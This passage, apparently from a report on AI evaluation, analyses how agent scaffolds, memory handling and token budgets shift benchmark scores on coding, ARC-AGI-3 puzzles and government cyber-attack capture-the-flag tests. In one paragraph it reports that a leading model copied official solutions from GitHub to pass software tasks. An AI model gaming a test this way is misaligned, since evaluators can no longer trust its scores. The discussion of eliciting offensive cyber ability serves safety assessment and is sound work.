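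The models also ran with reasoning turned off, although the preregistration had specified that it would be on. Starace made the change because the cost of reasoning was hard to predict. The change applied to every scaffold, but it may still have affected how they compared. A model that reasons at length before it acts can make its own plan, so a separate planning step would probably add less with reasoning on, a setting many people use.

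### The starting point

A scaffold's gain is the difference between two scores, so it depends on the weaker scaffold as much as on the stronger one. METR says it usually tries out scaffolds on a small set of development tasks, chooses one, and fixes any spurious failures before the main measurement begins. Claude Code and Codex therefore had to beat a scaffold that already suited the model, while the planning scaffolds on GAIA only had to beat a public default that nobody had adjusted for the experiment.

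An assessor can't judge a scaffold by its name. The LangChain version of ReAct did worse than a basic loop in 2024, METR's version tied with Claude Code in 2026, and the version in the GAIA experiment came last on Level 2 for four of the five models. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that another version was the worst of four scaffolds for all three models on τ-bench, which simulates customer service. GPT-4o scored 67 per cent with the best scaffold and 40 per cent with the worst, but there were only 15 tasks, each attempted once, so the difference is four tasks.

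In 2026, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed results for 18 models from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs the same models in several scaffolds. They found that scaffolds had large effects, but cautioned that these were measured relative to a general-purpose scaffold. Many of the other scaffolds would have looked far better against a baseline that allowed no tool calls.

A large measured gain can therefore mean that the new scaffold was excellent or that the earlier one was poor. The second possibility is more worrying for readers of a safety report, because it means the model could already do more than its evaluators thought, and anyone with a sensible scaffold could have found that out.

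### What training has absorbed

Another explanation for the small gains at METR is the trend Guo and colleagues described, in which developers train models to do what scaffolds used to do for them. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* gives an example. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish its work too early when it neared the limit of its context window, so Anthropic's engineers made the scaffold clear the context from time to time. Opus 4.5 did not do this, so the resets became "dead weight".

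Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026) provide the most detailed evidence in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*. They tested agents on MLE-bench, where an agent trains machine-learning models for past competitions on the website Kaggle and earns a medal if its result would have won one against the human entrants. Like METR in 2024, they added parts of the scaffold one at a time, but held the model, hardware and time limit fixed within each comparison.

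The first scaffold was a chat scaffold. The model had to write a whole program in one reply, and the scaffold ran it and returned any error messages. The next scaffold let the model work directly in a folder with the data, where it could read and write files and run commands. This change produced the largest improvement in the study.

In the next test, the scaffold ran a series of these sessions and chose which earlier solution each should build on. Some versions always continued from the latest or best solution, one balanced good solutions against less explored ones, and one started from scratch every time. None was significantly better than the others. A single 24-hour session in which the model, mostly GLM 5.2, made all these decisions itself won more medals than any of them.

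Adding more agents to the long session did not help either. In tests on 14 competitions, the single session won medals in 56 per cent of attempts. The figure was 45 per cent with helpers, 52 per cent with three parallel copies, and 33 per cent with three copies that could message one another. The parallel copies sometimes produced better solutions, but the scaffold was less successful at selecting the best one to submit.

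Brilliantov and colleagues then compared the long session with four published scaffolds for this kind of work. With GLM 5.2, the long session won medals in 62.5 per cent of attempts, against 47.1 per cent for the best published scaffold. A published scaffold was ahead on average only with a smaller model, Gemma 4 31B, and that difference could have been due to chance. In the logs, the stronger models did much of the searching that the published scaffolds were designed to impose. They tried unusual techniques, kept useful code and concentrated on the score towards the end.

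Brilliantov and colleagues suggest from this that training a model to work as a coding agent substitutes for hand-built scaffolding. This is reasonable, but they did not test one model before and after such training, and the models they compared differ in many other ways. They may also have tuned their own agent more carefully than the published agents, although they fixed bugs in the published agents and tried different settings to reduce this risk.

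Scaffolds still mattered in these results, since the biggest gain came from one scaffold component, direct access to files and commands. The final DeepSeek V4 models gained more from that access than the preview versions did. If further agent training explains this difference, such training makes good tools more valuable while making complicated orchestration less valuable.

Other results fit the absorption argument only in part:

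- On a benchmark of software repairs, the spread between scaffolds fell from 20 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to about 4 for Opus 4 and 4.5, in figures that Guo and colleagues collected from different sources.
- *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) describes strong models writing scaffolds for weaker ones. The best of these scaffolds raised a model's score from 0.49 to 0.91. Stronger models had less room to improve, and a scaffold could spoil answers that they already got right.
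- *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) reports that a small added procedure still improved an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model than those in METR's comparison, on two sets of puzzles. On a set of command-line tasks the changes were small and mixed.

If the argument is broadly right, an assessor can learn a lot from testing a well-trained model in a simple loop with a shell, but mainly about the kinds of work its developer trained it to do. In 2024 METR gave a related warning that dangerous abilities might have more room for improvement than the ordinary tasks in its test. Testing a base model in the same loop would also badly underestimate what it could do if someone else obtained the weights and post-trained it. In METR's study, post-training raised the score from 5 to 30 per cent.

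### The task and the fit

How much a scaffold helps also depends on the task. METR's time-horizon tasks are mostly self-contained problems in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, where a shell gives the agent most of what it needs. Many GAIA questions require finding information on the web, so a search tool may help more with them than a better agent loop.

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how similarly the same models rank under different scaffolds. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, the rankings scored 0.85 on CORE-Bench and 0.15 on Online Mind2Web, which tests the use of websites. The Online Mind2Web estimate is very uncertain, and the true value could be anywhere from almost zero to 0.58. A scaffold chosen on coding tasks may therefore be a poor choice for assessing something else.

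Some models also do better in some scaffolds for reasons that have little to do with how capable they are. In preliminary runs by METR, Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct than in Triframe, while GPT-5 did better in Triframe. On GAIA Level 2, with the defect runs left out, all three Claude models did clearly better in planner-actor-rater than in ReAct, but Gemini and GPT-5.5 did not. Gundlach and colleagues found that replacing their baseline scaffold with a specialised research scaffold on GAIA helped some models and hurt others, whereas a scaffold for scientific programming helped every model they compared.

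Training may create some of this fit. Gundlach and colleagues speculate that Anthropic could train Claude inside Claude Code and adjust the two together, which outsiders could not easily copy. The evidence for Opus 4.5 is mixed. In *AgencyBench* (2026), its performance on only ten scenarios rose by 20.5 per cent when the benchmark's general scaffold was replaced with Anthropic's own agent kit. Two models from other companies, GLM-4.6 and MiniMax-M2, also improved in Anthropic's kit, perhaps because their developers had trained them to work with it. In *PostTrainBench* (2026), where agents try to improve small language models by training them, Opus 4.5 scored 17.1 per cent in Claude Code and 17.3 per cent in OpenCode, an open-source scaffold that works with many models. OpenAI's and Google's models did better in their own companies' scaffolds than in OpenCode.

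## One model under several scaffolds on coding tasks and ARC-AGI-3

Teams often submit the same model to public coding-agent leaderboards in their own scaffolds, and the scores often differ widely. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an agent gets a written instruction and a sandboxed computer, and hidden tests check the result. Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, collected the entries for Claude Opus 4.6. The model scored 58.0 per cent in Claude Code, 62.9 per cent in Terminus 2 (the benchmark's own scaffold) and 79.8 per cent in ForgeCode. Zhang and colleagues list 76.4 per cent for Meta-Harness, which automatically searches for better scaffold code, but their table does not name the model.

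SWE-bench Pro consists of long programming tasks from real software projects. Zhang and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9 per cent on it in a standard scaffold called SEAL and 55.4 per cent in Claude Code. This 9.5-point difference is about twice the 4.9-point gap between the best and sixth-best models in SEAL.

Claude Code was the weakest scaffold on the Terminal-Bench list but the stronger of the two on SWE-bench Pro. In METR's tests, it tied with a plain loop.

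### What the better scaffolds changed

Teams that improve a scaffold usually change several things at once, so it is hard to tell which ones mattered. In one case that Zhang and colleagues collected, the software company LangChain raised its score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 52.8 to 66.5 per cent without changing the model. It did so by rewriting the prompt, adding software between the model and its tools, and adding steps for checking the work. Sometimes the improvement came from removing parts of the scaffold. Vercel, another software company, cut its agent's tools from 15 to 2 and saw its success rate rise from 80 to 100 per cent.

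Zhang and colleagues also ran an experiment of their own, with GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 on 100 software repairs. They built three scaffolds:

- A minimal one, with no retries after a failed tool call and no way to compress a long history.
- An improved one, which retried failed calls, shortened the tool descriptions and kept the history to what was relevant.
- A full one, which also made the agent check itself at every step, detected repeated actions and could return to an earlier state.

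The improved scaffold scored 3.5 to 7 points higher than the minimal one, depending on the model, and the full scaffold added another 1.5 to 9. Zhang and colleagues concluded from the logs that the full scaffold's further gain came mainly from checking and recovery. None of these components contains information about the bugs, so the gains were revealed or composed.

Leaderboard gaps are much harder to interpret because nobody controlled what differed between entries. Zhang and colleagues point out that the data are observational, because different teams built the scaffolds with different amounts of engineering effort. A team can study its agent's failures on the public tasks, adjust the scaffold and submit its best version, so part of the score may come from tuning to that particular test. Gorinova and colleagues add that entries may differ in the model's reasoning effort, a setting that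 controls how much it thinks before answering. The gap between the best and worst of nine entries will also be larger than the typical gap between two.

Many of the tasks were also flawed. In July 2026 OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken, according to *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026). Dan, Da and colleagues reviewed the 731 public tasks themselves and repaired or discarded 480. In 141 of these, the main fault was that the hidden tests required something the instructions never mentioned, such as an exact name or value.

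Other faults made the tasks too easy. One leading model had copied the official solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When the researchers blocked the site, it solved only 237 of those. The other 114 make up about 16 per cent of the test. A scaffold with web access can therefore give an agent a much higher score without making it better at programming. The scores for Opus 4.5 don't show whether anything similar contributed to its 9.5-point gap.

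### The same tasks, with the scaffold as the only difference

Dan and colleagues released the remaining 642 tasks as a cleaner test and used it to compare scaffolds under controlled conditions. They ran three models with downloadable weights in three scaffolds. Mini-swe-agent gives the model only a command line and stops any command that runs longer than 30 seconds. Pi and OpenCode add tools for reading, searching and editing files, and don't have the 30-second limit. Every agent had 50 minutes per task and no internet access. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

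| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6 | 96.6 | 96.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5 | 96.0 | 97.7 |
| Inkling | 89.9 | 84.1 | 91.6 |

The scaffold made almost no difference to the scores of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. Only one of the six comparisons for these two models showed a statistically significant gap, of 1.7 points, and one such result in six could easily be chance. Inkling did clearly worse in Pi, scoring 5.8 points lower than in mini-swe-agent and 7.5 points lower than in OpenCode.

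Dan and colleagues then split up the variance in outcomes, meaning how much the results of individual attempts differed. The choice of task accounted for 31.7 per cent, the model for 2.7 per cent and the scaffold for 0.3 per cent. Particular pairings of model and scaffold accounted for another 0.4 per cent. None of these factors explained the remaining 65 per cent.

A figure of 0.3 per cent sounds like proof that scaffolds are irrelevant, but a share of variance is very different from a gap in average scores. Each attempt counts as 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. If the average success rate is p, the variance of the outcomes is p(1−p). Suppose half the attempts use one scaffold and half use another, and their success rates differ by d. The scaffold's share of the variance is then:

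share = (d/2)² / (p(1−p))

With an average success rate of 50 per cent, a 10-point gap between scaffolds gives a share of only 1 per cent. Even the gap of almost 22 points between Claude Code and ForgeCode would give only 5 to 6 per cent. The shares are small because the result of any single attempt depends mostly on luck and how hard the task is. A 10-point gap would still matter a lot to a company choosing an agent for thousands of tasks.

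In the test by Dan and colleagues, the three models averaged 92.2 per cent in Pi and 95.2 per cent in OpenCode, with their mini-swe-agent average in between. This 3-point spread accounts for about 0.3 per cent of the variance, a figure that makes the small effect look even smaller than it is.

An overall share also doesn't show which models the scaffold affected. Pi's average combines a large drop for Inkling with a slight gain for GLM-5.3. The 2.7 per cent attributed to the model comes almost entirely from Inkling, because the other two models' averages were within a point of each other. Each combination of model and scaffold had only one counted attempt per task, so the unexplained 65 per cent could also include cases where a scaffold reliably helped with some tasks and hurt with others.

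The high scores also left little room for improvement. On the 51 hardest tasks, Inkling solved 21 in Pi and 32 in OpenCode, a gap of about 22 percentage points. GLM-5.3 solved 43 or 44 in every scaffold, and Kimi K3 solved between 41 and 45. The sample is small, but it suggests that the scaffold still matters when a task is near the limit of what a model can do.

Zhang and colleagues found the opposite, with an average variance between scaffolds 7.8 times the variance between models. The two studies' designs explain much of the difference. Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose models with similar leaderboard scores, which kept the variance between models low, and their minimal scaffold lacked features that most working scaffolds have. Dan and colleagues compared three scaffolds in actual use and included a noticeably weaker model. Either ratio could change completely with a different choice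 of models or scaffolds, so an assessor can't use either to predict how much a new scaffold will add.

### Costs and habits

The scaffold had a larger effect on token use. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-swe-agent, with nearly the same success rate. GLM-5.3 used between 3.5 and 3.7 million in all three scaffolds. A tight token budget could therefore create a gap in success rates between scaffolds that disappears with a larger budget.

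How the agents spent their time depended more on the model. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 spent at least 30 per cent of their time testing and building in every scaffold, while Inkling spent 42 to 51 per cent of its time reading and searching. For all three models, running the tests after the last edit was associated with roughly double the odds of success, even after Dan and colleagues accounted for the scaffold, the programming language and the length of the run. A scaffold that forced Inkling to run the tests at the end might therefore help, but nobody tried this. The association may also arise because agents are more likely to run final tests on tasks that are going well.

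Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, reached similar conclusions about success rates in a smaller study. They ran Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 in three open-source scaffolds (Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK) on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, an extended version of Terminal-Bench. The instructions were almost identical, and each of the 300 attempts had a 15-minute limit. Qwen solved 48 per cent of the tasks in Goose and 50 per cent in each of the other two. MiniMax solved 38 per cent in Goose and 46 per cent in each of the others. That 8-point gap is only four tasks, and its margin of error runs from 0 to 18 points.

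Vats and Golev's main finding was that OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. However, Goose's reported total works out at only 550 to 750 tokens per turn. This is implausibly low, because agents normally resend the whole session on every turn. Goose's counter probably leaves out some of the resent text, and they mention different ways of counting tokens as a possible cause. The ratio between OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK, which both count the resent text, was 1.4 for Qwen and 1.8 for MiniMax. These ratios are more believable, and they are close to the twofold difference for Kimi K3.

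Agents also failed in different ways depending on the scaffold, and the pattern was similar for both models. In OpenHands-SDK, agents more often submitted a plausible but wrong solution or used up their 40 turns. OpenCode had no limit on turns, and its agents were more likely to run out of time. In Goose, agents that got stuck tended to stop without submitting a wrong solution. These differences may matter more to someone supervising an agent than a few points of success rate.

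### Program sampling on the first ARC-AGI

Scaffolds have made a much bigger difference on the puzzles published by ARC Prize, a foundation that tests how well AI systems handle unfamiliar problems. In ARC-AGI-1, the first set, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

In June 2024, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, used GPT-4o to score about 50 per cent on the public test puzzles. His scaffold had the model write thousands of short programs for each puzzle, ran them on the example pairs and kept the programs that gave the right grids. Because the scaffold could check programs against the examples, it could succeed even if almost all of them were wrong. By the formula for retries, if each program has a 1 in 1,000 chance of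 being right, 8,000 programs are almost certain to include at least one that is.

GPT-4o had to write the right program occasionally, and the scaffold turned that rare success into a usable answer. But *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), the report on that year's competition, notes that basic brute-force program search alone could have reached 49 per cent on these puzzles as early as 2020. A score of about 50 per cent from a system that samples and checks programs is therefore weak evidence about the model's own understanding.

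The approach also worked on the harder ARC-AGI-2. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on these benchmarks, reports that a scaffold from the company Poetiq scored 54 per cent with Gemini 3 Pro by refining programs over several rounds, at $30 per puzzle.

### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 uses interactive games. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize's technical report, the agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and responds by pressing a key or clicking on a cell. It has to discover the rules and the goal by playing, and later levels combine what it learned in earlier ones.

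On ARC-AGI-3, the score for each level an agent completes is found by dividing the human baseline's number of actions by the agent's and squaring the result. An agent that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25 per cent for that level, and later levels count for more. The overall score therefore depends on efficiency as well as completion, and an agent that finished every level with 26 per cent more actions than the baseline would score about 63 per cent. When the benchmark launched in March 2026, no leading model scored above 0.5 per cent on the official test, although people could complete every game without training.

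ARC Prize ran the official tests in a deliberately simple scaffold, which it now calls Standard. It prompted the model to reply with an action and told it that its entire reply would carry over to the next turn. Notes in the reply therefore remained available on later turns, but the private reasoning that current models produce before replying did not.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) identified two problems with this arrangement. After each action, the scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again from the list of past moves and its own short notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the scaffold also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped text with a summary. On the 25 public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and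 it used about a sixth as many output tokens.

OpenAI benefits from a higher score, but its explanation is reasonable. It says its models are trained to work with their earlier reasoning available, and that ChatGPT and Codex keep that reasoning. The Standard scaffold therefore tested the model in conditions unlike both its training and its normal use.

In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results for a newer model in two scaffolds. One of them, Provider Adapter, uses each company's own features for managing its models' memory. With Astra, it preserved the model's reasoning between turns, in a form that ARC Prize could not read, and condensed long conversations. The table shows the scores on the semi-private games, which ARC Prize keeps unpublished for testing commercial models.

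| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| xhigh | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| high | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| none | 35.2 | 96.7 |

The headline scores, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent, come from different effort settings. When both scaffolds use the same setting, the gap ranges from 36 points at maximum effort to about 80 at low effort. Extra spending can't explain the gap, because the Provider Adapter runs cost less at every setting. On the games that Astra solved in both scaffolds, the Provider Adapter runs used 49 per cent fewer tokens.

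Oddly, Astra did twice as well in the Standard scaffold with no reasoning as with low reasoning. The scaffold kept the model's visible replies but not its private reasoning, so the model may have done better with no reasoning because it did more of its thinking in the replies. ARC Prize does not offer an explanation, and testing this one directly would require comparing the model's notes at the two settings.

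ARC Prize still treats the Standard score as the like-for-like comparison between models. Every company's model gets the same minimal interface and all the information needed to play, and has to decide for itself what to write down. ARC Prize also believes that a future system with general intelligence should manage under these conditions. The Provider Adapter score measures how well a model performs with the features its developer designed for it. ARC Prize now reports both scores.

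TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many outlets, including TNW, mixed results from the two scaffolds when they compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from the Standard scaffold. Astra scored 62.7 per cent in that scaffold, still a very large improvement on the older model.

### Which part of the memory mattered

OpenAI reported only the combined effect of keeping the reasoning and summarising the history. Lencevicius (2026), in *When the Harness Decides Success*, tried to separate them with Gemini 3.8 Flash on four of the public games. The average scores were:

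- 9 in the Standard scaffold.
- 63 when the scaffold summarised old turns instead of dropping them.
- 36 when it also left out the prompt's invitation to take notes.
- 72 in the Provider Adapter, which keeps the reasoning as well but has no invitation to take notes.

On these figures, a summary plus visible notes achieved most of the gain without access to the old reasoning. Any scaffold can ask any model for a summary, so ARC Prize could probably have kept a common interface for comparing companies and still avoided much of the memory loss.

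The evidence is thin, however. Lencevicius chose games on which the published gap was already large and counted one run per game in each version. Two runs of the Standard scaffold on one game, FT09, scored 58 and 18. Keeping the reasoning accounts for either 57 or 35 per cent of the total gap across the four games, depending on which of two FT09 runs of the version without notes is counted. The direction of the overall effect is much more certain than the size of each part.

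A separate experiment by Lencevicius helps explain when lost memory matters. GPT-6 Luna, a low-cost OpenAI model, had to use a fact that had appeared earlier in a made-up task. When the scaffold had dropped the fact but the model could look it up again, it did so and succeeded in all 200 episodes. When the model had no way to look it up, it succeeded in only 15, about what it would achieve by guessing among the ten options. Failure is unavoidable when the fact can't be recovered, but the comparison shows that a model can repair some memory losses itself. In ARC-AGI-3, the rules that an agent has worked out do not appear on the screen, so it can only recover them by experimenting again, which uses up actions and lowers its score.

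GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 each scored nearly the same on software tasks under three quite different scaffolds, but results on ARC-AGI-3 changed greatly when the scaffold handled memory differently. One reason may be that coding agents can usually reread the files and rerun the tests.

### Did the scaffold reveal Astra's ability?

One possible explanation for Astra's two scores is that the model could already play the games but the Standard scaffold hindered it. This can be right only if the better scaffold, the Provider Adapter, supplied none of the solution. It meets this condition because it contains no strategies for the games and preserved only records of play and the model's own work.

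Other scaffolds on the same benchmark pass this test less clearly. ARC Prize's technical report describes an early trial in which hired researchers built scaffolds while looking at three of the public games. With a scaffold known as Duke, Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game but stayed at 0 on another. ARC Prize attributes the success to "the right handcrafted strategy", which would mean that the scaffold supplied at least part of the gain. For this reason, ARC Prize keeps scaffolds built for the benchmark off its official leaderboard.

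A scaffold can also handle some of the perception for the model. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) notes that the benchmark does not fix the format in which the model receives the game, which could be an image, a grid of symbols, a list of objects or a description of what has changed. ARC Prize takes the Duke result as evidence that perception was not the limiting factor. *DiG-bench* (2026) gives some reason to doubt this. Its researchers rewrote five public games as short strings of text, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.4 per cent on the official test, cleared every level. But some of the original puzzles were spatial and could not be copied exactly, so the text versions may also have been easier in other ways.

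ARC Prize also tested Astra in PRO-LONG, a scaffold that let it write and run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict patrols. The computer did the searching by running these programs. ARC Prize describes the results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

On the other reading, which Guo and colleagues adopt, performance is a property of the model and scaffold together. Gorinova and colleagues likewise argue that comparing two leaderboard scores means comparing whole systems rather than just models. Dan and colleagues follow this approach by reporting each result for a particular combination of model, reasoning effort and scaffold.

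This is clearly right as an account of what a test measures, since a model can't play a game without a scaffold. But the model and the scaffold may not deserve equal credit, and we can still learn something about the model. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3 per cent on the public games with retained reasoning and summaries. Astra scored at least 96.7 per cent with similar support on the semi-private games, which ARC Prize designed to be harder. Most of that difference must come from the models.

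The two readings are compatible, because a score can belong to the combination of model and scaffold even when a gap between scores is mostly due to one of them. For Astra, the evidence favours calling the gain revealed if the baseline is a scaffold that keeps what the model writes. Someone whose baseline is a single call to the model might call the gain composed, because the scaffold joined many calls into one continuous attempt. Under either label, the ability to learn these games came from the model.

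The Standard score is useful to assessors for ranking models, but it was far too low as an estimate of what Astra could do for someone using ordinary features of OpenAI's own software. Gorinova and colleagues want every leaderboard entry to include at least one comparison in which something other than the model changes, and Zhang and colleagues recommend testing at least two models in at least two scaffolds. Following either recommendation would have exposed the problem with ARC-AGI-3 if one of the scaffolds had kept the model's reasoning.

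The best clue to this gain was in the scaffold's code, which discarded the reasoning and cut off long histories. Anyone who read it could have guessed that fixing this would help. The size of the gain was much harder to foresee. It was 25 points for GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games and between 36 and 80 points for Astra on the semi-private ones, depending on the reasoning effort.

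## Cyber tests with larger budgets and improved agents

GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 depended heavily on how the scaffold handled memory. A much simpler setting, the limit on how many tokens an agent may use, can also affect scores heavily. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, found that tests with a low token limit can miss much of what recent models can do in cybersecurity.

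### Attempts of 50 million tokens

Evaluators limit the length of attempts to keep tests affordable and comparable. For a long time this seemed harmless, because most models soon lost track of their work or failed to recover from a mistake, and a larger budget added cost without improving the result. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, reports that this began to change with models released in November 2025.

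AISI worked with Irregular, a company that tests AI models on security tasks. Each ran some of its own private tasks on models released before and during that month. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns (rounds of model output and tool results). Recent models benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than typical tests allow.

Both scaffolds compressed older history so that the agents could continue beyond a single context window. Everything the model reads counts toward the token limit, including history the scaffold resends. An agent that rereads 130,000 tokens at every call would use up 50 million tokens in about 385 calls.

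AISI's tasks were capture-the-flag challenges, in which an agent must find and submit a piece of text, the flag, hidden in a practice system with deliberate weaknesses. Agents solved about 8 per cent of the tasks only after the token limit rose from 10 million to 50 million, so a test with the lower limit would have made those tasks seem beyond the models.

AISI researchers later published a larger set of results. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, analysed ten models, released between April 2025 and April 2026, on 71 of these tasks. Every model had five attempts at each task in the same kind of simple scaffold. For each attempt i that succeeded, they noted κ_i, the number of tokens used up to that point. The score at any smaller budget t is then:

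S(t) = (number of attempts with κ_i ≤ t) / (number of all attempts)

One long attempt therefore also gives a result for every shorter limit, provided the agent would have behaved the same way under that limit. By this measure, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens, so even their scores at that limit are lower bounds.

### Growth with the logarithm of the budget

AISI found that success grew roughly with the logarithm of the budget, which means that each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of percentage points. If c is the gain per doubling and B₀ is a starting budget, then:

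S(B) = S(B₀) + c × log₂(B/B₀)

AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens and 30 per cent with 50 million. Going from 2 to 50 million takes about 4.6 doublings, so c is about 5.4 points per doubling. The table below is an illustration based on these numbers and contains no measurements. Its last column includes the tokens spent on failures and assumes that an attempt ends as soon as it succeeds.

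| Token budget per attempt | Success rate | Extra budget per added point | Tokens spent per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 5% | – | 40 million |
| 4 million | 10% | 0.4 million | 37 million |
| 8 million | 16% | 0.7 million | 46 million |
| 16 million | 21% | 1.5 million | 65 million |
| 32 million | 27% | 3.0 million | 98 million |
| 64 million | 32% | 5.9 million | 152 million |

Going from 2 to 4 million tokens adds as many points as going from 32 to 64 million, at a sixteenth of the extra budget. On an ordinary graph the curve seems to flatten early, and an evaluator could easily take this for the model's limit. But someone willing to double the budget again would still gain another five points. (The relation has to break down eventually, because no score can exceed 100 per cent.)

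AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from July 2026, offers a likely reason for this pattern. For 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, AISI compared the time a skilled human would need with the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve the task. The tokens grew as a power of the human time, with an exponent between about 0.7 and 1.0. A task that takes a person ten times as long would therefore need 5 to 10 times as many tokens. (AISI's rounded examples, thousands of tokens for a one-minute task and millions for an hour-long one, imply a steeper rise than this.)

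If a test contains tasks of many lengths, from minutes to many hours, each doubling of the budget brings another group of them within reach. The gain per doubling would then depend partly on the mix of tasks, not only on the model.

A low token limit cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI estimates that The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

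### Cost per success

Since the curve has no obvious end, evaluators need a way to decide when to stop. Irregular proposed looking at the cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeeded. If ten attempts cost $10 each and two succeed, each success costs $50. AISI's attempts cost about $10 on average, and none reached $60. Irregular's ranged from under $1 for easy tasks to $20 for most hard ones, with a few close to $100.

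With a very small budget, the cost per success is high because almost every attempt fails. It falls as the budget grows and more attempts succeed, but eventually rises again because the extra tokens mostly go to agents that have already made a fatal mistake or met a problem they can't solve. AISI and Irregular both found this dip on their difficult tasks. AISI suggests that evaluators look for the budget with the lowest cost per success, to avoid paying for unproductive tokens.

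The lowest cost per success is a good guide to what an attack would cost, but not always to what the model can do. Cost per success falls only while the next success costs less than the average so far. In the illustrative table, it is lowest at about 4 million tokens, where the model succeeds 10 per cent of the time, but with 64 million tokens the model would succeed 32 per cent of the time. The lowest point should come at a larger budget if the set contains only hard tasks, such as those AISI and Irregular used for this analysis, because agents rarely solve them early. Even then, an attacker determined to break into a particular system might pay far more than the lowest cost per success.

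*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) argues that capability within a cost limit is more relevant than peak capability to the teams that defend an organisation's systems every day. That seems right for a buyer comparing products, but an assessor who has to rule out a dangerous ability needs to know the peak. In later work that reflects this need, AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether the hardest tasks a model can solve stop getting harder as the budget grows.

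### Newer models gain more from the same budget

In the joint experiment, larger budgets helped both older and newer models, but they helped the newer ones more. McFadyen and colleagues found the same across ten models. They measured how many points each model gained per tenfold increase in tokens once it had begun to solve tasks. Ranking the models by this gain gave almost the same order as ranking them by release date (rank correlation 0.94).

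They also looked at where the improvement came from. On tasks of average difficulty, their regression estimates imply these changes from the oldest model to the newest:

- The share of tasks that a model solved in at least two of its five attempts rose by about 49 percentage points.
- On the tasks it could solve, its success rate per attempt rose by about 22 points.
- It needed only about a quarter as many output tokens to solve them.

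The budget therefore affects estimates of how fast models are improving. In July, AISI estimated 80 per cent time horizons for cyber tasks at two token budgets. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours with 50 million. For the strongest models, it rose from about 2 hours to 14. The trend for models released over the past year was about 60 per cent steeper with the larger budget. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* puts the doubling times at 67 to 91 days with 2.5 million tokens and 40 to 50 days with 50 million.

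The 14-hour figure is less reliable than the others. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, estimates that the longest task in the set would take an expert 12 hours and that only six tasks would take eight hours or more. Unless AISI had added longer tasks by July, the 14-hour figure comes from extending the fitted curve beyond any task the agents attempted. Progress was also uneven, with newer models doing worse than their predecessors on 10 to 30 per cent of tasks, depending on the task set.

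AISI had kept its 2.5-million limit for these trends so that it could compare new models with old ones. It acknowledged that the limit and its simple scaffold both understate what models can do. Without the limit, success rates were too high to calculate a time horizon. Even with the limit, Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt. A single fixed budget can therefore be useful for tracking change over time but misleading about any one model.

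### Whose gain is it?

AISI cautions that it can't say precisely how much of the gain comes from the scaffold and how much from the model. But all the models ran in the same type of scaffold with the same budget, so the extra benefit for newer models must come mostly from the models themselves. Their developers had presumably trained them to handle longer tasks.

However, a given model gains only when the scaffold allows a long attempt and compresses the history well enough for the agent to continue. The gains were revealed or composed rather than supplied, because neither a larger budget nor a summary of the agent's own work adds information about how to break into a system. An assessment of the model that used only short tests could miss these gains completely, even though the ability to use the budget is in the weights.

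Ordinary progress charts are less useful here. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that average success on its hard tasks rose from almost zero in mid-2025 to about 60 per cent by late autumn. Irregular attributes the rise to a combination of better reasoning, training data and scaffolds. Each point on its chart comes from different models and scaffolds, so nobody can tell from the chart how much each cause contributed.

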